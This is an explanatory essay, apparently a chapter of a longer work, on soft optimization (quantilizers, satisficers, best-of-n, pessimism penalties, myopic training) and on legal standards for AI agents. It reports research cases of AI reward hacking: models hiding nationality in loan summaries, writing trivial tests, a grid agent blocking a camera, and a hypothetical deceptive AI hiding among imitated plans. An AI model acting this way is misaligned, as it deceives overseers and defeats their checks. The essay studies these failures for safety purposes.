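Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that average true quality can change direction at most once as best-of-n draws more candidates: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When quality rises and then falls, they call the setting at which it peaks, such as the number of candidates, the "hacking threshold". This threshold is not an amount of value that an answer must reach.

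Because there is at most one turning point, a developer who can measure true quality can find the peak by looking for the setting at which quality stops improving. Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm, HedgeTune, that does this for three rules:

- *Best-of-n*, where the developer adjusts the number of candidates.
- *Soft best-of-n*, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, with weights proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is zero, the rule ignores the scores. If λ is 5 and two candidates score 0.9 and 0.5, it picks the better one about 88% of the time. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.
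- *Best-of-Poisson*, which varies the number of candidates at random around a chosen average. This comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence.

In one experiment, the experimenters controlled where the proxy went wrong. Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt, and the experimenters reversed the relation between proxy and true quality for only the highest-scoring answers. True quality rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true quality than best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates.

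In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models as proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference comparisons, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the measure of true quality. Some of the proxies led to the same rise and fall, and the right setting of λ avoided the fall. Where a proxy conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means ignoring the proxy.

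These results support the idea that optimizing less can produce better answers as well as safer ones. But the method requires at least a sample of true scores, and a sample can easily miss a rare disaster. If the charity checked the true effects of 100 plans chosen at random, it would have about a 90% chance of missing the fraud. If it did miss it, the charity would conclude that more selection is always better, because the other plans do no harm. A quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on finding the harmful plan.

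### Correcting the score instead of limiting selection

Another approach is to keep choosing the top-ranked answer but lower the scores that seem least trustworthy. Researchers call this pessimism. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general form as

corrected score = score − λ × uncertainty

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty.

The uncertainty is hard to measure. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. They used ordinary answers from the language model as training data, so the network's error is small for familiar answers and large for strange ones. This error serves as the penalty.

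They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small language model, on questions with a single correct answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The second network learned only from GSM8K. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates.

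| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. For example, on a problem about laundry, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was a long, step-by-step solution that reached the wrong number and didn't follow the required format. With the penalty, the same answer ranked 996th.

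On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. This resembles Carey's finding that plain imitation can beat a mixture of imitation and optimization when the proxy is poor. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% when the reward model was used with the penalty.

Yu and colleagues argue that limiting selection directly is too conservative, because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, even those the reward model probably scores correctly. Their example is a method by Audrey Huang and colleagues that keeps the chosen answers statistically close to the base model's. The method prevents answer quality from declining as the number of candidates grows, but Yu and colleagues say it seldom beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen number of candidates.

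Pessimism can recover more of the benefit of a good answer that looks slightly unusual, but it protects against harm only if the harm looks unusual too. The charity's fraud might be a conventional letter with one false sentence. The penalty would then be small, and the AI would choose the fraud whenever it was among the candidates. With 512 candidates, the chance of that is about 40%. Yu and colleagues also found that larger detector networks, which predicted the reward model's representations more accurately, were worse at telling unusual answers from familiar ones.

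Designers could combine the two approaches by having a quantilizer rank plans by a pessimistic score and then draw at random from the top fraction. The pessimistic score would remove some of the errors that designers can detect, and the random draw would limit the damage from the errors that remain.

### Agents that act over many steps

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues reported that most methods for limiting optimization had not been tested in frontier systems, the most capable at the time. They expected satisficers and quantilizers to perform too poorly because both restrict all of an agent's planning and execution.

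The experiments with best-of-n count against that expectation for single answers. When the proxy was flawed, drawing fewer candidates or choosing less greedily among them often improved true quality rather than reducing it. The expectation is more plausible for long tasks, because the factors from separate draws multiply. To keep the total factor below 10 over 100 steps, an agent could discard only the worst 2.3% of options at each step.

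Tests since that assessment have done little to settle the matter. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and *From Curiosity to Caution* both used small models and examined the choice of a single answer. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tested SITAlign, a method that makes answers as helpful as possible while requiring them to reach a threshold for harmlessness. SITAlign met the threshold, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated it more helpful than the best earlier method by a margin of 22.3%. The paper calls this "satisficing", but SITAlign satisfices only on harmlessness. It still maximizes helpfulness, so it can exploit any error in how helpfulness is measured.

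None of these experiments used a quantilizer to control an agent whose early actions change what it can do later. The evidence on such agents comes from Carey's games, the grid world of Everitt and colleagues, and simulations such as the insulin example. In those settings, limiting optimization helped against crude proxies, but the agents were far too simple to plan around the limit.

Shah and colleagues made an exception to their remark about untested methods only for myopic training with approval feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for later rewards, so an agent can learn to set up a trick and get rewarded for it afterwards. Myopic training removes that credit. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) rewarded each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. This approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the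 action will be, made without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

They compared the two kinds of training in three settings, the first two with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model:

- *Writing and passing tests.* The model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that it had not seen. With myopic training, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the unseen ones.
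- *Judging loans.* The model first summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision, while cash flow was right only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With myopic training, nationality had no effect on its decisions.
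- *Blocking a camera.* In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. An agent trained to plan ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes, while the myopic agent pushed in one.

The method failed when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each task, then used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

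This is the best evidence that limiting optimization can work in a language model trained to act, but each task had only two steps, and longer sequences appeared only in the grid world. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that myopic training does not prevent single-step cheating, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answers. They expect the method to rule out some excellent strategies that no overseer would foresee, and they did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose failures were still limited.

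Under myopic training, the agent still learns to take the most highly rewarded action at each step, so its optimization pressure has no limit, unlike a quantilizer's. Myopic training would help the charity prevent fraud that needs preparation, such as registering a fake organization in January to collect donations in March, because the AI would get no credit for the January step unless the overseer approved of it. But it wouldn't necessarily protect the widower who receives a fundraising call every week. Each call raises money on its own, so the AI would keep calling until the overseer noticed the pattern and objected.

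A myopic agent's performance depends heavily on its overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested the effect of replacing the perfect overseer in the grid world with a learned one. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while a myopic agent with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath trained models to predict whether an action belonged to honest or cheating behaviour, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The best of the resulting agents never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

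Heath attributes this to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps and the original experiments used about a million. An agent that usually fails at the task has had little chance to discover the cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer would restrain a competent agent.

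## Should the cutoff be a rank or an amount of value?

A quantilizer accepts a fixed top share of its base distribution, while Simon's satisficer accepts any option that reaches a fixed value. The two cutoffs can select the same plans one year and very different plans the next. Moral philosophers face a similar choice, because "good enough" can mean good in itself or nearly as good as possible.

### Good enough, or nearly the best

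In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes two forms of moral satisficing, both of which he finds in Slote's work. In the absolute-level form, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed threshold of goodness. In the comparative form, an outcome is good enough if it is fairly close to the best one available to the agent.

Both the absolute-level and comparative forms allow the agent to stop short of the best when things are well below the threshold and the agent could raise them somewhat above it. The two forms disagree if things will stay below the threshold whatever the agent does. The absolute-level form then requires as much as maximizing would, while the comparative form still requires only a reasonable share of the possible improvement. If things are already above the threshold, the absolute-level form requires nothing, so the comparative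 form is more demanding.

Hurka rejects the comparative form for pleasure and pain because it would allow someone to relieve only part of a person's intense pain when they could relieve all of it without any sacrifice. He finds the absolute-level form attractive for pleasure and pain, since nobody has a duty to fetch a snack for a person who is already content. But he doesn't think it suits achievement. A Bach or an Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold with little effort, and it seems wrong that their duty to develop their talents would end there.

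A threshold makes more sense for some goals than for others. A charity that needs $20,000 for a new roof has a natural threshold, but one that pays for pain relief doesn't, because more money would relieve more pain.

Both forms can be dangerous in an AI. If no plan reaches the threshold, an AI that follows the absolute-level form has to take the top-ranked plan. Under the comparative form, the top-ranked plan, which designers have most reason to distrust, sets the standard for all the others. Suppose the AI accepts any plan that would raise at least 80% as much as the best one. If the fraud would raise $25,000 and 99 honest plans would raise $20,000 or more, 100 plans pass. But if the fraud would raise $1 million, the cutoff rises to $800,000 and only the fraud passes.

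A quantilizer uses a third kind of cutoff, a rank within a base distribution. The table shows the plans that pass each cutoff after a change, starting from a case where 100 of the 1,000 plans pass each one.

| Cutoff | 1,000 worthless plans join the list | The fraud's proceeds rise to $1 million | All proceeds halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $20,000 | The same 100 | The same 100 | None |
| At least 80% of the highest proceeds | The same 100 | Only the fraud | The same 100 |
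| Top tenth | The same 100 and 100 weaker ones | The same 100 | The same 100 |

A rank depends only on the order of the plans, so designers can use it even when the size of a score means little. This is useful with reward models trained on comparisons between answers. That training determines the gap between two scores but not where zero is, so "80% of the best score" has no definite meaning.

### Drawing until a plan passes

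Simon's stopping rule and the quantilizer are sometimes the same rule. Suppose an AI draws plans from the base distribution one at a time and takes the first that reaches a threshold. Let s be the total base probability of the plans that reach it. The AI takes a particular acceptable plan a if it draws a first, or draws one unacceptable plan and then a, or two unacceptable plans and then a, and so on. The probabilities add up to:

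P(a) = B(a) + (1 − s) × B(a) + (1 − s)² × B(a) + … = B(a)/s

A quantilizer chooses each plan a that falls entirely within its top fraction q with probability B(a)/q. The two rules are therefore identical when q equals s, the share of the base distribution that passes the value cutoff.

In the research proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb uses this version of quantilization and adjusts the threshold to control how hard the AI optimizes. Kolb notes that this version is slightly more restrictive than the original. In the smaller charity with five plans, a threshold can give a q of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, but not 0.2, because that would mean keeping only half of the dinner's share.

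The match depends on where the plans come from. If the AI searches for lucrative plans instead of drawing them from the base distribution, it might find the fraud early and stop there. Simon's stopping rule determines when the search ends but not the order in which options are considered, so it doesn't limit optimization pressure by itself.

Drawing plans also becomes slower as the threshold rises. If two plans in 1,000 pass, the AI needs 500 draws on average to find one. Kolb therefore proposes training an AI on a score that levels off near the threshold, while keeping its behaviour close to the base distribution. A capped score did not restrain the AI that painted cars pink, because that AI was still a maximizer. In Kolb's design, the restraint comes from the base distribution.

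In the fundraising case, 100 of the 1,000 plans normally reach $20,000, which gives an expected harm of 10. If a recession reduces what honest plans can raise, so that only the fraud and one honest plan still reach $20,000, the AI will choose the fraud half the time. The expected harm and the optimization pressure both rise from 10 to 500, even though the threshold stays the same.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still draw from 100 plans, and the expected harm would still be 10. But most of those plans would now raise less than the $20,000 the charity needs for its roof. A fixed rank lets the quality of the plans vary in this way, while a fixed value would exclude the inadequate plans but let the optimization pressure vary.

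Designers can limit both by also capping the number of draws. Suppose the AI does nothing if none of its first ten draws is acceptable. It then can't choose any plan with more than ten times its base probability, for the same reason that best-of-10 can't. In an ordinary year, it finds an acceptable plan 65% of the time, and the expected harm is about 6.5. In the recession, it finds one only 2% of the time, and the expected harm is just under 10. This works well if doing nothing is safe and the charity can ask a person to take over.

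### Adding worthless plans

With a rank cutoff, adding bad options to a list can make another option good enough, which seems odd. Suppose we add 1,000 plans that would raise nothing to the original 1,000, and the base distribution makes all 2,000 equally likely. The top tenth now contains 200 plans, so those ranked 101 to 200 qualify, although they would raise no more money than before.

The AI's choices become worse on average but safer. Its chance of committing the fraud falls from 1% to 0.5%, so the expected harm falls from 10 to 5. With a threshold of $20,000, the same 100 plans would pass and the expected harm would stay at 10. The designers could match the threshold's result by lowering the quantilizer's q to 0.05. So a given q doesn't represent a fixed degree of caution. A q of 0.1 is more cautious when half of the base distribution comes from people whose plans raise nothing than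 when all of it comes from skilled fundraisers.

A moral standard based on rank would be hard to defend for the same reason. Suppose people had a duty to give more to charity than nine-tenths of their neighbours. If many people who gave nothing moved in, the existing residents could meet the standard by giving less, even though the need for their money had not fallen.

Worthless plans affect a quantilizer only if they change the base distribution, as these do. The problem is more serious when designers give every item on a list the same probability, because the result then depends on how many times each plan is listed. Suppose the list includes 1,000 wordings of the fraud and the 999 honest plans. The top tenth of this list is all fraud. If the probabilities came from human behaviour instead, the 1,000 wordings would share the fraud's original probability of 1 in 1,000, and the AI would still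 have only a 1% chance of committing it. This is one reason MIRI warns that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify the base distribution.

The level of detail in the list of actions also matters. If an AI quantilizes over entries like "hold a dinner" and then chooses the details to raise as much money as possible, it might deceive the guests. The cost bound doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the details also follow the base distribution.

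Sometimes the options are people who can react to the cutoff. A reader of Carey's blog post *When to use quantilization* (2019) discussed teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If teachers get a bonus for reaching a fixed score, a good teacher who expects to reach it has little reason to teach to the test. If the bonus goes to the top tenth of teachers, even a good teacher may have to teach to the test to keep up. A fixed value is better in this respect, but weak teachers would still have a reason to teach to the test.

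### How much gain is worth how much risk

Some philosophers think that no fixed amount of value could separate permissible acts from wrong ones. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, points out that the good an act does may have little to do with how much it burdens the agent. A low threshold lets people refuse to do enormous good even when it would take almost no effort, while a high one can require a great sacrifice for a tiny improvement.

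Richard Yetter Chappell suggested limiting the burden on the agent instead. Weber objects that even a small burden can be too much to demand if bearing it achieves very little. Someone with a spare bouquet would please an elderly neighbour by taking it over in bad weather, but doesn't seem blameworthy for staying in a comfortable chair. A very large burden can also be obligatory. A person trapped on a railway track may not blow up a train full of passengers to avoid being run over.

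Weber's alternative uses a ratio. When act a does more good than act b but is also more burdensome, the ratio is:

(goodness of a − goodness of b) / (burden of a − burden of b)

If the ratio is high enough, b is wrong. It is also wrong to choose an act when a better one is no more burdensome. Suppose a volunteer can raise $20,000, or $25,000 by working ten more weekends, which would bring in $500 each. If morality requires extra work only when it brings in at least $1,000 a weekend, the volunteer may settle for $20,000. But if raising $25,000 took only one more weekend, the volunteer would have to do it. A threshold of $20,000 would let the volunteer settle for $20,000 in both cases.

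Designers can choose q by a similar comparison, using optimization pressure instead of burden. Suppose again that estimated proceeds rise evenly from $0 to $25,000, and that the charity counts each unit of harm as a $1,000 loss. The base distribution's expected harm is 1, so each extra unit of pressure can increase the expected loss from harm by up to $1,000.

| Pressure (1/q) | Average proceeds | Gain from the last unit of pressure |
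|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,500 | – |
| 2 | $18,750 | $6,250 |
| 3 | $20,833 | $2,083 |
| 4 | $21,875 | $1,042 |
| 5 | $22,500 | $625 |

Raising the pressure from 3 to 4 is barely worth the risk, and raising it from 4 to 5 is not. If fractional values are allowed, the best pressure is about 3.5, which corresponds to the q of 0.28 that gave the highest net gain in the comparison with best-of-n.

Carey argues that the best q depends on how steeply the score rises towards the top of the ranking. If all plans score about the same, optimizing gains little and the AI might as well imitate the base distribution. In the charity's case, this would be true if even the top-ranked plan raised less than $2,000. If there were no hidden harm, the AI could maximize among the actions people actually take. But if there is any, the possible loss grows in proportion to 1/q, and Carey thinks scores would almost never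 rise fast enough to make maximizing worthwhile.

This method requires the designers to know how much hidden harm the base distribution does. Jeremy Gillen, who has worked on soft optimization, objected in 2023 that they usually don't know this, or how much harm would be too much. He proposed deriving q by testing the proxy against true values on ordinary cases that the designers had not used to build it. They could use the results to calculate a limit on the proxy's average error across the base distribution. The AI would then choose the probabilities with the best guaranteed result, given that limit.

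A simplified version of Gillen's proposal can be applied to the charity. If tests show that estimated proceeds, minus the cost of any harm, are wrong by at most $1,000 on average, the best q is again 0.28. If better tests or a better proxy lowered that limit to $100, the best q would be about 0.09. So an AI could optimize harder as its designers gained evidence that the proxy was accurate. In Gillen's toy example, which had 40 possible policies, q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about the proxy improved.

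Rare disasters make such a limit difficult to establish. Suppose the charity draws 100 plans from the base distribution, investigates them thoroughly and finds no fraud. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 3% of plans could still be fraudulent. If each fraud does 1,000 units of harm, the average error could be as high as $30,000, which is more than any plan raises. The charity would need about 3,000 clean draws to bring the limit down to $1,000. Checking all 1,000 plans on the list would be quicker, but an AI that can write its own plans has no such list. If the harm from a single plan has no known maximum, no number of clean draws can establish a limit.

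Gillen acknowledged that people can test a proxy only on outcomes they can evaluate, and that the method would limit an AI's abilities so much that developers would be tempted to bypass it. One reader worried that developers would always want to allow a little more optimization, since each small step would do little visible damage. Gillen replied that a q derived from evidence might be harder to tamper with than one picked by hand.

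### Discarding the top-ranked plans

In some of Gillen's examples, the best probabilities differed from a quantilizer's by leaving out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates were least reliable. Alex Altair (2023), in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asked why this isn't standard. If the most extreme plans are the dangerous ones, an AI could draw from those between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

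This works very well in the fundraising case. The AI discards the top 10 plans and chooses uniformly at random from the next 90. It never commits the fraud, and the average rank of its choices worsens only from 50.5 to 55.5.

But discarding the top plans makes Taylor's guarantee slightly worse. An adversary who can put the harm anywhere will put it on the remaining plans. Each of these now has a 1 in 90 chance of being chosen instead of 1 in 100, so the worst-case expected harm rises from 10 to about 11. The AI also raises less money. Designers should therefore discard the top plans if they have good reason to believe the harm is concentrated there. They can still choose at random among the rest, so that the usual kind of bound applies even if they are wrong.

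Random errors can also justify discarding the top-scoring plans, even if no plan is harmful. Suppose one plan's estimated proceeds are $10 million because of a typing error. The plan is probably no better than average, so the charity would do better with one with a believable estimate of $24,000. *AISC team report* (2023), from an AI Safety Camp project on soft optimization, works through several examples of this kind. In one, the typical error varies greatly between actions, while true values stay within a narrow range. The best action then has only a modest proxy score. Among actions with very high scores, the expected true value falls back towards the average, because such scores consist almost entirely of error.

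This does not happen with every kind of error. When large errors are rarer than large true values, a higher score is still good evidence of a better action, so discarding the top-scoring actions loses some of the best ones. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of its error. The AI Safety Camp team also found a case with several sources of error, where the expected true value rose and fell repeatedly as the proxy score increased. In that case, discarding the top-scoring actions would not remove the dips at lower scores.

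If designers knew exactly how the errors and true values were distributed, they would not need a cutoff. They could calculate each plan's expected true value and choose the plan with the highest. But the team warns that small mistakes about these distributions can bring the original problem back, because the AI would then be maximizing a new proxy.

One reply to Altair said that discarding the top-ranked actions suits some tasks better than others. It is sensible for an AI that stacks blocks, because an action at the 99th percentile is good enough and the few above it may exploit a fault in the scoring. It is less useful for finding a cure for cancer, because the successful plan might be one that almost no human would choose, and the AI could have discarded it.

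## Can ordinary human behaviour set the limits of AI action?

A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution, because the bound on its expected harm is a multiple of the harm expected from that distribution. Designers therefore need a distribution they could sample from many times without getting a terrible action. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay that develops part of Taylor's paper, points out that nobody knows how to write one down. The usual proposal, which Taylor also made, is to copy what people do. People do plenty of harm, but very few of their everyday actions end in catastrophe. This record is evidence even about dangers that nobody has identified. For example, if a common way of raising money were ruinous, charities would have been ruined by now, even if nobody understood why.

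### What people do and what a reasonable person would do

"Ordinary human behaviour" can mean how often people take an action in some situation (a frequency) or what a reasonable person would do there (a norm). A quantilizer's base distribution describes frequencies, while courts mostly apply a norm.

Under the English law of negligence, a person is liable if they breach a duty of care they owe someone, causing harm and loss (*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, 2026). Since Donoghue v Stevenson (1932), the duty has been to take reasonable care to avoid acts that could foreseeably injure the people closely affected by them. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) give the example of a grocery store that has to clean up a spill. The law requires more than minimal care, but not extraordinary care. A court could find out how long most stores take, but it would still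 have to decide how long a store should take.

Common practice can fall short of reasonable care. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American appeal court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs did not yet carry radios, but the court thought the whole trade might have been too slow to adopt them.

People seem to combine what is common with what is ideal when they judge what is reasonable. Patel and colleagues describe a 2018 survey in which Kevin Tobia asked over two hundred people about thirteen quantities, such as how many weeks late a building project finishes. Their "reasonable" answers tended to fall between what they thought average and what they thought ideal. An AI that copied average behaviour would therefore fall short of what many people call reasonable.

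Agency law covers people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which defines an agent as someone who acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The Restatement also says that an agent's authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes, so an assistant whose employer says "get me a table at any price" has no authority to spend the employer's life savings.

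Desai and Riedl do not want courts to treat AI agents like human agents, because software does not respond to incentives and penalties as an employee does. They use agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, then look for technical ways to do so. For example, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests can limit what an AI agent can do. They also find that computer science has no counterpart to an agent's duty of loyalty, and they want developers to train AIs to be loyal.

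Other legal scholars have proposed standards of care for AI, but they disagree about what AI should be compared with. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports a test from Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of everyone who does the task, AI and human. Suppose the weights are shares of the work, and people cause 1 unit of harm per task while AIs cause 3. If people do 90% of the work, the average is 1.2. If AIs do 90%, the average is 2.8, and an AI that causes two and a half times as much harm as a person counts as reasonable.

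Even so, while people still do most of the work, this test is stricter than the cost bound, which allows an AI to cause more expected harm than a person, up to a limit. The charity's quantilizer satisfies its bound but fails the test by a wide margin, because its expected harm is 10 and a typical fundraiser's is 1.

*Operational Agency* (2026) compares a developer with a prudent expert, and notes that courts consider above-average skill when judging whether someone was careful enough. *Acting with AI* (2026) instead proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" based on how the developer built the system. The standard would require, among other things, checkpoints where an AI agent must get a person's confirmation. One case behind the proposal involves personal agents that allegedly committed their users to large sponsorship payments.

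### Problems with copying people

How often people act badly depends on the situation. A typical fundraiser might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing fraud overall, but a 1 in 20 chance when the charity is nearly bankrupt and nobody checks the accounts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks fraud first in that situation will commit it half the time. The designers could use data only from fundraisers with a good record, but then they would be using a norm to choose whose behaviour to copy.

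An act that is harmless when one person does it can also become harmful when an AI does it much faster or more often. A fundraiser who phones every house in a street is at worst a nuisance, but an AI that phones a million houses in an evening might jam the network. Desai and Riedl make a similar point about ordinary mistakes, which an AI agent's speed could make more frequent and more damaging.

In the cost bound, c(a) has to be the expected harm of action a when the AI takes it. Designers who estimate it from human records may get it wrong. If every action does at most s times as much harm when the AI takes it, the correct bound is:

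AI's expected harm ≤ (s/q) × expected harm of people's actions

With q = 0.1 and s = 50, the AI could do 500 times as much harm as a person. If an act is completely harmless when a person does it, no value of s is large enough, since any multiple of zero is zero. The designers could avoid this by including the quantity in the description of the action. "Phone a million houses this evening" has almost no probability under human behaviour, so a quantilizer would almost never do it. But the charity would also lose most of the benefit of a fast AI.

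The same thing happens with any useful action that people almost never take. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that an AI that drew once from the actions of good people would be very unlikely to take over the world, and equally unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Selecting from many draws helps only slowly, because each doubling of the draws adds one "bit" of optimization. Reaching 10 bits requires about 1,000 draws, and 20 bits about a million.

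The reasonable-person standard handles new solutions better than quantilization does, because a new way to solve a chemistry problem can be reasonable even if nobody has thought of it before. But a reasonable person avoids only harms they could foresee. If a fundraising plan had a danger that no careful person would notice, the standard would allow the AI to choose the plan every time. A quantilizer would still choose it at most 1/q times as often as people do.

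### A language model as the base distribution

Nobody has a table of how likely a typical person is to take each possible action, but a language model trained on human writing could estimate these probabilities. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests giving the model a prompt that introduces the writer as a good person with a particular task and leads into the writer's plan for doing it. The designers could then quantilize by sampling such plans.

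The essay raises some difficulties with this. The model might write as someone who wrongly believes they are good. Designers who want better plans can describe the writer as extremely capable, but the model may then imagine a brilliant biologist whose invention makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. With enough selection, the plan might come from something other than a human, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist.

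For example, suppose that one in a million of the model's plans is the kind a deceptive AI would produce, and that all such plans score extremely well.

| Level required | Share of human plans that reach it | Chance that a plan at that level is the deceptive AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 in 100 | about 0.01% |
| Outstanding | 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |
| Almost unheard of | 1 in 10,000,000 | about 91% |

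The model hasn't changed between the rows. Asking for a level that people hardly ever reach removes the people.

The cost bound accounts for this danger when the designers select by score, because reaching the third level would need a q of about one in a million. But it doesn't account for selection by prompt. Describing the writer as extremely capable might make some plan 1,000 times as likely, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might then multiply that likelihood by ten. The plan would be 10,000 times as likely as it was for an ordinary writer, but a designer who looked only at q would see only the factor of 10.

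The essay concludes that quantilizing adds little to a language model, since it increases the model's danger about as much as its power. One reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than AIs that don't imitate people, so comparing them with a plain language model misses the point. This reader was more worried that the training text itself might not be safe.

Another reader suggested raising the baseline gradually by training the model on its own best work, so that its idea of fairly good biology improves. The essay's author thought this better than asking for superhuman work directly, but saw no reason why small steps couldn't lead from an average human to a dangerous AI. The factors multiply here too, so if each round keeps the better half of the model's work, ten rounds can make a plan 1,024 times as likely as it was in the original human work.

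### When the AI stays close to an imitation

A language model also imitates people imperfectly, and an AI can exploit the difference. Suppose no fundraiser would ever forge a donor's signature, but the model gives forgery a probability of 1 in 10,000 because its training data can't rule it out. This error barely affects the usual training loss, which mainly penalizes a model for giving low probability to what people did. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses this model could commit forgery 1 time in 100. It would satisfy the cost bound relative to the model, even though the same bound relative to real fundraisers would forbid forgery altogether.

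Cohen and colleagues proved that, as measured by KL divergence, an AI can be very close to a model that is very close to a trusted person and still be infinitely far from that person.

Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher seems to be an example. A budget of 10 for the whole conversation corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. They doubted that even 1 in 22,000 of the real conversations in the training data had a teacher who stayed silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the AI kept within its budget relative to the language model but exceeded it relative to people. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it chose the original model's over the trained AI's about 85% of the time at this budget and 89% at a budget of 20.

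Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every explanation of human behaviour a computer could run, and gives more weight to shorter ones. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Take any explanation of how the humans behave. It has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts that they will pursue the AI's reward almost as well as possible.
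2. Until the event happens, the twin fits the evidence exactly as well as the original, so no amount of past data counts against it.
3. The twin is only slightly longer, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a way of searching for good plans. If this takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives the twins a weight of at least 2^−Δ relative to the originals.
4. When the event happens, the AI can switch to pursuing its reward. The total divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits, however long the AI continues.

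So even if the humans would never behave this way, the imitator can't rule it out. More data helps only by making new events harder to describe simply, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous amounts of data.

This threat is smaller for a quantilizer that draws only once. If Δ is 100 bits, the imitator may assign the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of only about 1 in 10³⁰, which a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise to 1 in 10²⁸. But an AI that quantilizes every step separately with q = 0.5 can double the probability each time, so 100 steps would cancel the whole factor of 10³⁰.

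No real language model works like the idealized imitator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems they tested were too weak to show the full failure. Their experiment supported the claim that a model tends not to rule out simple behaviour and that an AI can exploit this. It did not test whether the highest-reward strategies are generally simple.

They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. This imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two explanations remain plausible in a situation the charity has never faced:

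| Action | First explanation | Second explanation | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Dinner | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Untried investment scheme | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask a person | – | – | 0.2 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks a person the remaining 20% of the time. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Cohen and colleagues used this to show that an AI that stays close to the cautious imitator also stays close to the people being imitated. The same inequality would restore the quantilizer's cost bound, because the quantilizer would give an action at most 1/q times the imitator's probability, and therefore at most 1/q times the human probability.

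The imitator also asks for help less often as it learns, but nobody knows how to compute the imitator in practice. Cohen and colleagues think that comparing several trained models might be a start, but are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that keeping an AI from acting in radically inhuman ways could limit how far it can outperform people.

### Claude and the police form

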